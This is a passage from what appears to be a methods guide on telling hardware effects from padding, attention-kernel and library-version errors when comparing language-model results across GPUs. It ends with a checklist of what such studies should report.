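A padding error can easily be mistaken for a hardware effect. Padding consists of filler tokens that a mask is supposed to make the model ignore. A card with more memory can process larger batches, which often need more padding, so the error may show up only on that card.

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately made ten language models treat filler tokens as real input. They put 1 to 128 filler tokens before each of 128 prompts and compared the activations with those from the unpadded prompts. The activations changed most in two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, and much less in the Gemma models. The direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts shifted in much the same pattern across models. If a researcher accidentally did the same when comparing a Llama 2 model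 with a Gemma model, the two could appear to differ in how they represent harm.

Padding can cause errors even when the mask is correct. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi describes putting four masked filler tokens before a sentence and getting a different continuation from GPT-2 than without them. A forum reply explained that the filler had shifted the position numbers of the real words.

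Some padding errors appear only at certain lengths. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh padded an image prompt for Google's Gemma 4 12B by 13 different amounts. Twelve changed the next-token logits by at most about 0.7, roughly as one might expect from bf16, but with 7 filler tokens one logit changed by 40. The prompt had 282 tokens, so the padded length was 289, and atbolsh later found that the error occurs whenever this length is one more than a multiple of 32. Text-only prompts were unaffected. Google reproduced the error. It also occurred with a single prompt in the batch, so a test that varies the batch size but not the padding could miss it.

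To check for padding errors, a researcher can run every prompt alone and without padding on both devices. If the difference disappears, batching caused it. The researcher can then restore the original batch size using prompts of equal length, which need no padding, to see whether the padding or the order of addition was responsible.

The attention implementation may also change with the GPU, since some kernels don't support older GPUs. On the L4, replacing only AlphaFold 3's attention kernel changed the top candidate in 13.7% of predictions, about as often as switching from the L4 to the A100 did. The researcher should therefore select an implementation by name instead of leaving the choice to the software.

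Library versions tend to change when a researcher sets up a new machine. The simplest test is to run the old and new versions on the same card. atbolsh did this with two versions of Hugging Face's transformers library and got bit-identical results, including the error, which ruled out the version change as the cause.

### What to report

One sentence can describe most of a setup. An invented example is "Llama-3.1-8B in bf16 on one NVIDIA A100 80 GB, driver 580.178.04, PyTorch 2.8.0 with CUDA 12.8, transformers 5.14.1, SDPA attention, TF32 off, batch size 8, left padding, seeds 1 to 3". A study that compares results from different devices should also report:

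- which conditions ran on which device, and whether the devices processed the same token IDs
- the result of the known-behaviour check on each device
- the noise floor, with the number of repeats and whether the program restarted between them
- the median and largest activation differences in a replay, by layer
- the share of generated texts that differed between devices
- the final statistic on each device, and the interval for the difference
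- the equivalence margin, if the study claims that the devices agree, and when the researcher chose it
- any settings that the researcher could not record or match
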